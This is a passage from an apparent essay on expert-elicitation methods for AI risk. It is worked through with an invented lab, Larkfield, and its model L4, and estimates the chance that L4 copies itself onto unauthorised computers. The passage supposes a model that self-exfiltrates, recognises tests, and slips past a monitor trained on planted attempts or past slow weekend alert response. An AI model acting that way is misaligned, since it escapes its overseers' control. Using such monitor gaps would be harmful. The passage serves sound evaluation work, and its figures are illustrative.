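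Because a model may be able to tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness), evaluators may need to hide seed questions about its behaviour from the model as well as from the experts. Volcanologists don't have this difficulty.

### An invented lab

The following example shows how an evaluator could still use the method. The company, its model, the experts and all the numbers are invented.

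Larkfield is an AI company whose staff use a model called L4 to write code. An evaluator wants to estimate the chance that, between 4 January and 4 July 2027, a copy of L4 will run for a day or longer on computers where nobody authorised it to run. The evaluator splits this into the chance that L4 tries at least once to copy itself onto such computers and the chance that, if it tries, a copy runs for a day or longer.

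Every expert gets the same summary of the evidence:

- A search of 2 million sessions found no attempt. The detector recognises 60% of known bad sessions, so the 95% upper bound is 2.5 attempts per million. Larkfield expects 4 million sessions in the next six months, so up to ten attempts would be consistent with the clean search.
- L4 made no attempt in 400 test runs, but said in 35% of them that it was probably being tested.
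- When told to copy itself, L4 succeeded in 7 of 10 trials.
- The monitor, which uses the same detector, caught 46 of 50 planted attempts.
- Larkfield's control description promises that staff respond to alerts within an hour. Two of six engineers, asked separately about the slowest recent response, described weekend alerts that nobody read until Monday.

Four outside experts give private estimates, discuss them and answer again. They are asked to assume at first that real attempts would look like the planted ones. They also answer ten seed questions about held-out catch rates, unpublished tests, a coming transcript search and L4's benchmark scores. The evaluator has fixed a calibration cut-off of 0.05 in advance. The tally shows how many true answers fell in each of an expert's four intervals, from lowest to highest:

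| Expert | Attempt | Copy runs for a day, if attempted | Both | Tally | Calibration | Information | Tested weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | 0, 2, 5, 3 | 0.036 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Security researcher | 5% | 20% | 1% | 1, 5, 3, 1 | 0.71 | 0.8 | 39% |
| Forecaster | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 0, 4, 5, 1 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 42% |
| Academic | 20% | 30% | 6% | 0, 3, 5, 2 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 18% |

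The combined estimate is 1.8% with equal weights and 1.6% with tested weights. The test removed the most optimistic expert, which alone would have raised the estimate, but it also gave the most worried expert a smaller share of the weight, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

All these estimates depend on the assumption about the planted attempts, which Larkfield's own engineers wrote. If real attempts look different, the monitor's 46 catches are much less reassuring. So is the clean search, because it used the same detector. The evaluator therefore asks each expert how likely the assumption is to be false, and what the risk would be in that case:

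| Expert | Risk if assumption true | Risk if false | Chance it is false | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Security researcher | 1% | 7% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Forecaster | 0.2% | 3% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Academic | 6% | 32% | 30% | 13.8% |

The pooled risk is now 4.0% with equal weights and 3.4% with tested weights. Removing the engineer's estimate and weighting the other three equally gives 5.3%. Doubt about the shared assumption has more than doubled the pooled estimate, while switching from equal to tested weights lowers it by about a sixth.

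The tested result is also fragile, because a single seed question, perhaps about a benchmark, could change the pooled risk threefold. If one of the academic's two answers above the 95% quantile had fallen just below it, their calibration score would have been 0.49 and the pooled risk 5.0%. If one more answer had landed just above that quantile, the score would have been 0.06 and the pooled risk 1.7%.

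Larkfield could learn more by asking an outside team to write 50 new sabotage attempts without seeing the old ones. If the monitor caught most of them and each expert then halved their doubt about the assumption, the equally weighted estimate would fall from 4.0% to 2.9%.

The evaluator had chosen equal weights for its main figure before seeing any answers, and publishes this:

> We estimate a 4% chance that, before 4 July 2027, a copy of L4 will run for at least a day on computers where nobody authorised it to run. This assumes the monitoring and staffing in place on 4 January 2027. Other reasonable ways of weighting our four experts give about 2% to 5%, and their individual estimates range from 0.1% to 14%. About two thirds of our estimate comes from the possibility that real attempts would look different from the ones Larkfield used to test its monitor. The estimate no longer applies if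 Larkfield deploys a more capable model or reduces its monitoring. It does not cover whether such a copy would cause a catastrophe, which we have not tested our experts' ability to judge.

Many readers will want the missing step from the 4% to catastrophe more than anything else in the verdict. The evaluator could ask the same experts to estimate it and publish their answers separately, weighted equally and clearly labelled as untested. Multiplying the 4% by their combined estimate would give a single figure for catastrophe, but readers might assume that the seed questions had tested all of it.
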